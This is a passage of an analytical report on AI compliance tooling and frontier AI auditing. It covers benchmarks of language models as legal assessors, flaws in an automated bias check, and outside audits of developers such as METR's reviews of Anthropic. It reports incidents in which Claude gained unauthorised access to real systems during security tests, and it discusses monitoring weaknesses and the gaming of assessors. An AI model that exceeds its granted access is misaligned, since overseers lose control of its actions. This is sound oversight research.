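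Outsiders cannot easily tell how involved regulators are in the commercial products. Modulos advertises that a financial supervisor in Slovenia uses the platform for its own AI oversight. Being a customer is some endorsement, but it does not mean the supervisor helped design the controls.

### Evidence that the tools work

Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed 226 tools from the research literature and found that only 82 (36%) came with evidence that anyone had checked whether they were usable or effective, even when a hypothetical case study counted as evidence. The review covered responsible AI in general and excluded tools available only on special request, so the figure does not describe the commercial platforms. Those may be worse documented, since vendors typically keep their implementations confidential, according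 to Yang and colleagues.

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners for an earlier survey, *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*. Many of the tools helped set standards and evaluate systems, but they often fell short of what practitioners needed to hold anyone accountable.

Open-source tools at least solve the problem of secret methods, because anyone can read how they reach their results, though those results may still be wrong. VerifyWise (2025) describes its platform as open source, and the two checkers in Tao and colleagues' sample that analyse test results or documents are also open source.

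Tao and colleagues provide the best independent evidence on this. They ran the same six fictional cases, from emotion recognition at work to a spam filter, through the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports. On average, 65% of a report's sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely", compared with 13% to 23% in the text collections linguists use to study hedging. Some caution is appropriate in legal advice, but the reports often did not specify which missing fact would settle the question. In the reports from the Commission's checker, 83% of sentences contained a hedge, the second-highest share among the eight tools.

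A chatbot-based checker was even less stable. It classified one system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, the chatbot corrected a wrong answer after the user objected. It may well also change a correct answer if a user objects. Tao and colleagues did not establish the correct legal answer for every output, so their study gives no overall accuracy rate.

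Developers of new tools have published small tests of them. The PASTA tool of Yang and colleagues uses a language model to compare a description of an AI system with five laws and policies, in under two minutes and for about $3. Its violation scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with experts' scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) tested its method on 37 compliance gaps from nine AI systems. Two experts identified the gaps, without a formal measure of their agreement at scale, and the test set lacked some types of gap, including those in data governance.

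### AIReg-Bench

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of language models as compliance assessors. Real technical documentation under the AI Act is rarely public, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to write some. The model first generated fictional AI systems for eight high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and exam proctoring. It was then given one of five articles of the Act (on risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, or accuracy and security), produced a plan for whether and how the system would breach it, and wrote a matching excerpt of documentation. The researchers steered a third of the 120 excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

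Six people with legal training, some of them still students, labelled the excerpts. Each excerpt went to three of them, who scored its probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also rated how realistic the excerpts were, and the median rating was 4 out of 5. Ten language models then did the same task, and the researchers compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores.

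The table shows weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance. The table also shows each model's average error in points and its bias, where a positive number means the model was more lenient than the lawyers.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Average error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
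| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.458 | −0.225 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.450 | −0.067 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.475 | +0.242 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.558 | +0.458 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.600 | −0.150 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.592 | +0.492 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 0.625 | −0.108 |
| o3 | 0.723 | 0.658 | −0.192 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 0.692 | +0.258 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.775 | +0.742 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the lawyers' median score on 113 of the 120 excerpts. In contrast, o3 mini scored higher than the lawyers on 54% of excerpts and lower on fewer than 2%. Scoring too high would matter to a regulator because a lenient assessor lets breaches through. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, its bias shrank but its agreement with the lawyers got worse.

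All ten models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones might score higher. A more serious limitation is that the lawyers whose scores serve as the benchmark often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale that also runs to 1, and Marino and colleagues call this too low for strong conclusions. Much of the variation came from one habitually strict annotator and one lenient one, and without those two the figure rises to 0.786. On one credit-scoring excerpt, the three scores were 1, 5 and 5. A model that matches the median is therefore matching the middle of a set of scores on which the lawyers themselves disagreed.

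The excerpts may also have been easier to tell apart than real documents. The lawyers gave the top score 13 to 15 times for each use. If the researchers spread the excerpts written to be compliant evenly, each use had five, which received 15 scores in total. The close match suggests that the lawyers gave nearly all of these excerpts the top score, and that some of the models' success came from separating clean documents from documents with a planted defect.

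More importantly, the excerpts did not describe real AI systems. Lawyers and models judged whether each text described a compliant system, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model would notice a false or incomplete description. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could write their documentation to get a favorable assessment from a model. The test also gave each model a single excerpt and a single turn, whereas the compliance professionals they interviewed described long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators. The benchmark reflects the law as of September 2025 and omits the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

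### Tools for developers of frontier models

Frontier developers have almost no public compliance tools designed for them. TechOps, AIReg-Bench and the mapping by Buscemi and colleagues all concentrate on high-risk systems, and Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tested their OSCAL extension on credit scoring and medical imaging. Yet the duties for general-purpose models already apply, while those for high-risk systems do not.

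Half of the 12 checkers cover Article 55, on models with systemic risk. But Tao and colleagues observe that many checkers treat general-purpose models mainly as a matter of classification, and a company that has paid for enough computing power to pass the threshold hardly needs a checker to tell it so. COMPL-AI, an academic tool, is more relevant because it links a model's benchmark results to requirements in the Act, such as resistance to cyberattacks under Articles 15 and 55. Benchmark scores could form part of the evaluation that Article 55 requires, but they would not justify a developer's conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable.

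The nearest thing to a tool for frontier developers is the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), a catalogue of controls with instructions for auditing companies that develop and train models. Some of its steps are good tests of a record. For instance, an auditor compares the developer's list of models with the logs of training jobs to see whether the list omits any models. In other steps, the auditor confirms that the developer signs its model files and tests models with adversarial inputs before release. The steps are written in prose for human auditors, with advice to use professional judgement, and the one on adversarial testing sets no minimum level of performance for a model.

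It is harder to prove that compliance tools for frontier developers don't exist than to show faults in the existing tools. The customers listed in Modulos' *AI governance that runs on a schedule* include PwC and a Swiss defence agency but no frontier developer, although vendors choose which customers to name. The few companies that train frontier models can afford to build their own software, which a survey of public tools would miss. They may also lack an agreed measure of compliance to build into it, since *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) lists measuring the compliance of large language models and other frontier systems as an open problem in the field.

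| Weakness in GDPR software | Evidence for AI tools | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Poor interoperability | Partly repeated. Credo AI and Modulos have APIs, but Credo AI names no shared schema; GLACIS and TruthVouch export OSCAL. | Moderate: mostly vendors' own documentation, with no test exchange between products |
| Manual, subjective answers | Repeated in checkers, where Tao and colleagues saw no validation of input; less so in platforms that scan or test systems. | Strong for checkers, moderate for platforms |
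| Vendors' own reading of the law | Partly repeated. Checkers word the same ban differently and few cover Articles 9 to 15, but the Commission offers a checker and templates. | Strong for checkers, weak for platforms that keep their methods confidential |
| No published proof that the tools work | Largely repeated. Kuehnert and colleagues found some validation for 82 of 226 tools; Marino and colleagues tested models on invented documents only. | Strong for research tools, weak for commercial platforms |
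| All four, in tools for frontier developers | Too few public tools to judge; the closest is a catalogue for human auditors. | Weak: developers' internal tools are not visible |

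## The case for generating evidence automatically

Many AI compliance tools still rely on people to describe a system after they have built it. Developers can instead produce the evidence while they build the system. They train a model by running a pipeline, a series of programs that prepare the data, fit the model and test the result. These programs already handle many of the facts an auditor will ask about, so they can write those facts to a file as they run.

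Suppose a bank trains a credit-scoring model in March, and in September an auditor asks which version of the customer data it used. By then the data has changed several times, and the engineer who ran the job may have left. If the pipeline recorded the version in March, the bank can answer without relying on anyone's memory. The pipeline can also stop the job when a check fails, whereas a compliance officer who finds the same problem in September can only report it. *Compliance by Design*, part of the documentation from the Spanish software company Venturalítica, describes policy as an input to the training run rather than a checklist to complete afterwards.

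In April 2026 Cilla Ugarte and colleagues published a working version of this approach, built on OSCAL. Cilla Ugarte founded Venturalítica, which develops the software they tested. The three co-authors, from a university in Madrid, declare no competing interests. The software is free and open source, but Venturalítica plans an enterprise cloud platform to go with it, so the company would gain if the format were widely adopted. The policy files and training script for the main trial are public, so the results are unusually easy to check.

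### OSCAL from catalogue to remediation plan

OSCAL consists of several linked formats, which NIST calls models. Each covers one stage in the life of a control. The table shows how they might apply to a lender that wants its model to approve women at no less than 80% of the rate for men.

| OSCAL model | Contents | Lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | A library of controls | Limits on bias, minimum accuracy, logging rules |
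| Profile | A selection of controls for one situation | The controls that apply to credit scoring |
| Component definition | How a product or tool implements particular controls | How the fairness software calculates approval rates |
| System security plan | How one complete system implements its controls | How the bank's lending system applies them |
| Assessment plan | What to test, when and against which criteria | Compare approval rates before each release; minimum 80% |
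| Assessment results | Outcomes, with values and times | 76% on 3 March; not satisfied |
| Plan of action and milestones | Failed controls and the work to fix them | Retrain the model by 1 April |

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues list six of these models and omit the system security plan, which Venturalítica's *Policy Authoring Guide* includes. All the models can be stored as JSON, XML or YAML, so a team can keep them next to its code and see who changed a threshold and when.

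The researchers had three reasons for extending OSCAL instead of inventing a format. Software for validating and converting OSCAL files already exists, and the format has some official backing in the United States, although the paper overstates how far the government's cloud security programme requires it. NIST also maintains a voluntary framework for AI risk, which makes an official OSCAL profile for AI at least plausible. A single control can cite that framework, the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI in an organisation), so a bank that follows all three doesn't have to document the same check three times.

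### Sixteen properties, three layers and seven probes

An ordinary OSCAL control has an identifier, a description and a list of properties, which is enough for a control such as "encrypt stored passwords". A check on a model also needs a formula, a limit and a time to run. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues therefore propose 16 new properties.

| Purpose | Properties |
|---|---|
| What to measure | `metric_key`, `operator`, `threshold`, `target_type` |
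| When and how to check it, and what follows | `lifecycle_phase`, `evaluation_method`, `evaluation_window`, `enforcement_mode`, `severity` |
| Which risk and company policy it serves | `risk_id`, `treatment_id`, `objective_id`, `policy_id` |
| Why the limit is defensible | `threshold_justification`, `risk_acceptance_criteria`, `stakeholder_consultation_ref` |

The last group is the most interesting for a regulator because its properties record where a threshold came from, what remaining risk the company accepts and whom it consulted. A compliance officer can easily type 0.80 into a threshold field without explaining any of this.

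Programs that do not recognise the new properties ignore them, so the extended files still work with existing OSCAL tools. But NIST's schema does not check what the new properties contain, so a justification that reads "to be decided" passes validation just as one that cites a medical guideline does. The schema also does not stop people from using the properties in different ways. In the paper, `enforcement_mode` determines whether a failed check halts the training run, but one of Venturalítica's own guides uses `severity` for that.

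The properties belong to the first of three layers, the policy layer, which consists of version-controlled files of controls. Some controls apply to the data before training and others to the model afterwards.

The second layer collects evidence through seven probes that run alongside the training script. One traces which library functions the script calls. Another computes hashes (digital fingerprints that change whenever a file does) of the data and the finished model. A third lists every software package in use. The others record the computing environment, the hardware load, the estimated carbon emissions and whether the policy checks ran. Most of this evidence describes the training run. It helps an auditor establish which model came from which data, but shows little about how the model behaves.

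Behaviour falls mainly under the third layer, enforcement, in which an engine calculates each measure, compares it with the threshold and acts on the result.

### One control from policy file to finding

The paper's example policy includes a control on gender bias in training data. A compliance officer gives it the identifier `credit-data-bias`, selects the measure `disparate_impact`, and requires a value of at least 0.8. The officer cites the four-fifths rule, a 1978 rule of thumb from US employment regulators, as justification. Under this rule, a hiring process deserves scrutiny if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The officer also links the control to an entry in the bank's risk register and specifies that training is blocked if the control fails.

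A developer then adds two commands around the existing training script, one to start the probes and one to load the policy. The engine looks up `disparate_impact` in its library of formulas, finds the relevant columns in the data, calculates the ratio and compares it with 0.8. It stores the measurement as an OSCAL "observation" and the verdict as a "finding", either satisfied or not satisfied.

If the control fails, the engine also creates a risk entry with the value, the threshold and the affected groups, and adds an open item to the remediation plan. Identifiers link the failed value to the risk, the planned treatment and the company policy behind it. At the end of the run, the software writes the assessment results and validates them against NIST's schema.

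Unlike the 2020 prototype by Ryan and colleagues, this check needs no manual answers, and an auditor with the same data and code can repeat the calculation. The compliance officer and the developer still have to choose the right calculation and apply it to the right columns.

### The two trials

The first trial used a credit-scoring model trained on the German Credit dataset, a standard set of 1,000 loans. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition of the data, dates the loans to 1973–1975 and lists 700 as good and 300 as bad. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues applied five controls, three to the data and two to the trained model.

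| Stage | Control | Value | Threshold | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Class imbalance | 0.429 | above 0.20 | Pass |
| Before training | Gender disparate impact | 0.818 | above 0.80 | Pass |
| Before training | Age disparate impact | 0.286 | above 0.50 | Fail |
| After training | Accuracy | 0.795 | at least 0.70 | Pass |
| After training | Gender demographic parity difference | 0.012 | below 0.10 | Pass |

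The last control compares the shares of men and women whom the model rates as good credit risks. To reduce that difference, the researchers gave each loan in the training data a weight of P(g)·P(y)/P(g,y). This is the share of loans that would combine group g with outcome y if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. In the usual counts from this dataset, 31% of borrowers are women and 30% of loans are bad, so if sex and outcome were unrelated, 9.3% of loans would be bad loans to women. The actual figure is 10.9%, so each of those loans counts as 0.85 of a loan in training, while each good loan to a woman counts as 1.08.

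Cilla Ugarte and colleagues report that the difference dropped to 0.012, but they don't give the earlier figure, so readers cannot tell how much the weights helped. The age control still failed because the weights addressed only gender. The software recorded the failure and opened a remediation item, as designed.

The second trial used a published model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The trial represents a hospital that buys a model and has to produce evidence for its own use of that model. The policy covered the accuracy of the outlines, broken down by patients' age and gender, and the engine produced 37 rows of results. The paper does not report any of the 37 values or which controls passed. It also places the system on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, although medical devices come under the Act's separate rules for regulated products.

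The trials show that the same software can produce OSCAL files for two very different kinds of model. The researchers also expect it to replace a recurring audit cost with a mostly one-off cost of setting up the pipeline, but they didn't measure time or money. No auditor or regulator tried to use the files.

### What the gender check measured

The gender control passed with a ratio of 0.818. But Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also describe the engine's breakdown by group, giving a "positive rate" of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, with a ratio of 0.787. That is below 0.80, so the control should have failed. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

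The two rates are also odd if "positive" means good credit, because they would mean that most borrowers had bad credit and that women did better than men, and neither is true of this dataset. *Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) gives the underlying counts as 109 of 310 women and 191 of 690 men. These add up to 300, the number of bad loans (the table's column headings for good and bad are swapped). *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) confirms that "positive" means bad credit here. It finds that women in the data are 27% more likely than men to have a "bad" score, which matches the two rates, since 35.16% is 1.27 times 27.68%.

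The percentages are therefore rates of bad credit, but the four-fifths rule compares rates of a favourable outcome. The rates of good credit are 64.84% for women and 72.32% for men. Their ratio is 0.897, comfortably above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

The company's documentation probably explains the remaining figure, 0.818. Venturalítica's *Full Lifecycle*, a walkthrough of the same trial with the same result, uses a column called Attribute9 for gender, whose four codes combine sex with marital status. Penn State's *Analysis of German Credit Data*, a set of course notes, gives enough detail to calculate the rate of good credit for each code, after correcting another pair of swapped headings. The lowest rate is 60.0%, for the 50 divorced or separated men, and the highest is 73.4%, for the largest group of men. Dividing the lowest rate by the highest gives 0.818.

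If this is how the software arrived at its figure, the control on gender bias passed because it compared two groups of men.

| Outcome counted | Groups compared | Rates | Ratio | Against 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad credit | "Men" and "women" | 27.68% and 35.16% | 0.787 | Fail |
| Good credit | "Women" and "men" | 64.84% and 72.32% | 0.897 | Pass |
| Bad credit | Lowest and highest of the four codes | 26.6% and 40.0% | 0.666 | Fail |
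| Good credit | Lowest and highest of the four codes | 60.0% and 73.4% | 0.818 | Pass |

Even the rows for men and women are unreliable. The 310 "women" are the borrowers with the second code. The original documentation at the UCI Machine Learning Repository labels them as women, while Penn State labels the same people as single men. According to UCI's corrected edition, the code covers both single men and women who are not single, so nobody can tell a borrower's sex from it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that years after the correction, many fairness studies were still using the column for sex. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues made the same mistake, and their software recorded it in a standard format.

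The four-fifths rule also may not apply here, because it concerns decisions, such as whom to hire, while the dataset records whether people who had already received a loan complied with the contract. The sample also deliberately includes a far higher share of bad loans than the bank had, so the ratio of good-credit rates would probably be closer to 1 among all the bank's borrowers.

Software that validates the results file would not detect any of this, because the file has the fields and structure the schema requires. None of the 16 properties specifies which outcome counts as favourable or which groups the engine should compare. Venturalítica's policy files have an extra field for the characteristic to examine, here "gender", but the software only matches that word to a column.

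According to Venturalítica's *Column Binding*, the software matches columns to concepts using a list of synonyms for each concept. Attribute9 is on the list for gender, and both "approved" and "default" are on the list for the target, the outcome to be predicted. A 1 would normally be good for the applicant in an "approved" column but bad in a "default" column. The company presents this matching as an advantage because a compliance officer can write "gender" once and let engineers connect the word to each new dataset. This saves work, but the meaning of the check then depends on a mapping that the officer may never see.

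Extra fields for the favourable outcome and the groups compared would have exposed the conflict between 0.818 and 0.787, but only someone who knows the data could have noticed the miscoded column.

### The other results in the same file

The remaining controls have similar but mostly smaller problems. In the company's walkthrough, the description of the class imbalance control requires the less common outcome to make up at least 20% of the data. The reported value of 0.429 is instead the ratio of bad loans to good ones (300 to 700). Bad loans make up 30% of the data, so it passes on either measure. But a dataset with 17% bad loans would have a ratio of 0.205 and pass the check, even though its share of bad loans is below the required 20%.

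The age control may have failed only because the software grouped borrowers too finely. The walkthrough gives the software each borrower's age in years, and the policy defines no age bands. With the five bands in Penn State's notes, the rate of good credit is lowest for borrowers aged 25 or under (57.9%) and highest for those aged 60 to 64 (75.0%). The ratio is 0.77, well above the threshold of 0.50. The reported 0.286 probably comes from much smaller groups, perhaps single years of age, in which a few bad loans can produce an extreme rate. A bank that followed the remediation plan might spend weeks on a disparity that is largely an artefact of the grouping.

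The accuracy threshold is too easy to meet. Since 70% of the loans are good, a program that approved every applicant would be correct about 70% of the time, which is roughly what the control requires. It would also treat men and women identically and so pass the other control on the trained model. The example in Venturalítica's policy guide sets the minimum accuracy at 0.80, and the trial model would have missed it with 0.795. The walkthrough does not justify the lower figure, although the paper proposes a property for this purpose.

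A results file can also omit controls. According to the policy guide, the software silently skips any control whose inputs are missing. If a developer forgets to supply the model's predictions, the checks on the model do not run, and the file could contain a set of passes with no sign that other checks were skipped. *Operationally Audit-Ready Dual-Flow Compliance Pipelines for Conformance Matrices* (2026) proposes a similar system that handles this better, because it marks every control as pass, fail or incomplete and does not let a model move to the next stage without sufficient evidence. The proposal has been checked only conceptually, on an illustrative example, and it does not claim that its output amounts to full legal compliance.

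These faults can be fixed, and they were found because the policy, the data and the expected output are all public. A bank's own records would not normally be public. An outsider could find such errors only with access to the data and the mapping. A regulator who received only the results file would see four passes and one failure.

### What the proposal leaves out

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues limit their claims to Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, the technical duties for high-risk systems, and exclude the organisational duties in Articles 16 and 17, such as running a quality management system. A pipeline can record that a test ran, but not whether the person responsible for the result had the authority to delay a release.

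The researchers have not tested the approach on language models or recommender systems, and they leave out general-purpose models with systemic risk because a separate part of the Act governs them. The architecture covers a system only until it reaches the market. Some of the new properties would let the same controls run on a live system, but the software to do this is still hypothetical. They add that the public would need a human-readable version of the files.

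These exclusions cover nearly everything that matters for frontier developers. The evidence layer should transfer fairly easily, since hashes of model files and logs of evaluation runs are useful whatever the model does. The policy layer is harder to transfer because it needs a number and a threshold for each risk, and the credit trial had trouble with five numbers on a 1,000-loan dataset that researchers have studied for decades.

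### Automated compliance as legal evidence

A regulator could also treat the use of approved software as evidence in itself, instead of examining what the software produces. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) make this case in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, as part of a wider argument about the cost of regulation. They expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, including safety evaluations, attempts to make a model misbehave, incident monitoring, and reports to regulators. Physical security, tests that require human participants, and mandatory waiting periods would remain.

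O'Keefe and Frazier mainly propose laws that take effect only once compliance can be automated cheaply. Their example is a law restricting the export of models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It would take effect after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% (all illustrative figures). The system would also have to be available to all firms on fair terms and produce a readable summary for human review. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that such a law could take effect too late if dangerous capabilities came before the tools to detect them.

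They argue that if a regulator can identify software that good, it could also reward the firms that use it properly. It might inspect them less often, or presume in enforcement cases that they had complied unless someone showed otherwise. A statute could go further and make proper use of the software conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would rule out negligence suits. They compare the presumption of compliance with a provider's reliance on a code of practice under the AI Act.

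They attach several conditions. The firm must implement the system properly, and it loses the protection if it supplies incomplete or misleading information or knowingly manipulates the system to get a favourable result. Ideally, the system should also resist manipulation. Regulators must be confident that the system achieves the intended safety results in use, and they should make sure that vendors compete, perhaps by approving systems only when there are several to choose from. A dominant vendor could charge so much that only rich firms would benefit.

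Venturalítica already advertises that its software turns a developer's code into "Legal Evidence", though no regulator has agreed to treat its output that way. The credit trial shows why the conditions matter. A bank that gave the software accurate data and followed the company's own walkthrough would have met the condition on honesty, yet received a pass on gender bias because of a faulty mapping supplied with the software. A regulator that approved such a product would therefore have to test its default settings and its use with each bank's data, as well as its formulas.

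If the approval created only a rebuttable presumption, a rejected applicant or an official could still point out that the check had compared men with men. But if the law made use of the software conclusive evidence of reasonable care, the applicant could not win a negligence suit even after proving the mistake.

Moreover, O'Keefe and Frazier have in mind AI agents that exercise judgement, which are harder to check than fixed formulas. Venturalítica's software uses a language model for one task that requires judgement, drafting the technical documentation required by the AI Act. The *60-Second Quickstart* reports an age disparity of 0.286, but the sample of drafted text on the same page gives it as 0.36. The sample may be outdated, but an approved system would have to avoid such errors reliably.

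That reliability would be difficult to establish for the most serious risks. To be 95% confident that a system misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, a regulator would have to test it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and see it catch every one. A regulator could construct that many test cases for credit scoring, but it would have far fewer real examples of models that help people engineer pathogens, and making more for the test would create the danger the law is meant to prevent.

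## The case for verification by outside auditors

Most of the material behind frontier developers' results is secret, unlike the material behind the credit-scoring trial. A regulator who receives a file of test results from one of these developers usually cannot repeat the tests or find out whether the developer ran others and left them out. Automation does not solve this, because the developer also controls the pipeline that writes the file.

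Advocates of outside auditing treat a developer's records, however well structured, as claims until an independent party with access to non-public information has checked them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out this view in detail. Some of its co-authors work for organisations that already assess frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. They also know from experience how little developers let outsiders see. At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user.

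### What an audit would examine

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as two activities, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". In verification, the auditor checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power a training run used. In evaluation, the auditor measures the company's systems and practices against a standard, which may be the law, industry practice or the company's own safety policy. A regulator can use verification to learn whether a record is true, but evaluation gives better evidence of whether the practice is safe, though only if the standard is a good one. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors need meaningful standards.

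An auditor can test a model thoroughly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company. Suppose the auditor finds that a public chatbot reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks. The company may run an internal version with fewer restrictions, which the auditor never saw. It may connect the public version to a new tool the following week, so the tested configuration no longer exists. A user may split an attack into requests that look harmless on their own and spread them over several chats. If the company keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on a poorly protected server, a thief can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

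Brundage and colleagues call these mistakes abstraction errors, because the auditor treats one part of the company as if it represented the whole. They want auditors to examine the company's models and systems, including unreleased versions and the filters around them. They also want auditors to examine its computing hardware, since even a secret training run needs chips. The third area is governance, which covers who approves a release, how the company responds to incidents, and what incentives staff had when they wrote the documents the auditor is reading. In the restaurant example, an auditor checking governance would ask who filled in the fridge's temperature sheet, and when.

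The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models and data or tampering with them, and harms that develop as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit could be a three-week test of one product or a permanent presence inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much confidence it justifies.

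| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of the company's own statements |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Some access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use and decisions; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
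| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal communications; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Little, apart from the absence of entirely new ways to cheat |

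After three weeks of API access, an AAL-1 auditor might report no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Such an audit can expose dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but it cannot show whether staff do what the company's documents say. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's evaluations and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. This can catch negligence and cherry-picked results, though probably not determined fraud.

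An AAL-3 auditor could catch most concealment, for instance by checking computing records for undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant for parties who expect each other to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest it might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

The levels measure the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety. An auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a regulator could not learn the result from a database entry that reads "AAL-2 audit completed".

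The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 its authors considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready during 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several risk assessments by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its October 2026 review covered the section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. Anthropic based its argument on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown severe misalignment across a model's behaviour was very unlikely, and that safeguards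 would probably limit some of the harm if Anthropic was wrong. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was low. Its previous report had called the risk very low, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary published at ai.rud.is.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed some wording after the company commented but kept all their conclusions.

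This was arguably less than an AAL-1 audit, which would include testing the system. Brundage and colleagues count METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at that level. For that review, METR also drew on other internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on trust in the safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the rating would detect a higher risk. The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was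 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### What a record format would not have supplied

Anthropic and METR both concluded that the risk was low, but for different reasons, and the reasons matter more than the conclusion. If the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, the next model may change that, whereas working safeguards may keep it low for longer. A schema with a field for overall risk would have recorded "low" in both cases. A better schema might also include a field for the reasons, but Anthropic would have entered its own, and a computer could not have detected that METR would find some of them unconvincing.

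The withheld examples would not have appeared in a public file in any format either. A schema could at least have required Anthropic to mark where it had removed something. Readers would then have known that examples were missing, but not that those examples suggested weaker monitoring.

In its next assessment, METR found a smaller gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though it had not yet doubled the pace. In the unpublished version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. On a form with a yes-or-no field for whether the factor was below two, "yes"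 would have been a valid answer and perhaps a true one.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

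Preparing for an outside review can also show a developer that its records are incomplete. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff discovered the set in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

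METR did not find the fourth incident itself, and Anthropic might have found it eventually. Still, the July list could have passed every automatic check for format and missing fields even though it omitted that incident.

### Cost and the shortage of auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. The threshold for California's stricter duties is $500 million in annual revenue, and the upper AAL-1 estimate is about 0.12% of that. Cost is therefore a weak objection for the largest companies, although audits also take up engineers' and safety staff's time. If only careful developers pay for audits, they bear a cost that their rivals avoid, which is an argument for making audits compulsory.

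The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix. An auditor may need to know about model training, cybersecurity, biological weapons and corporate governance, and people with those skills can often work for the developers instead. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because it has too few staff. Some METR evaluations have been small. In one evaluation, of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR added a few tests of its own during ten business days of API access.

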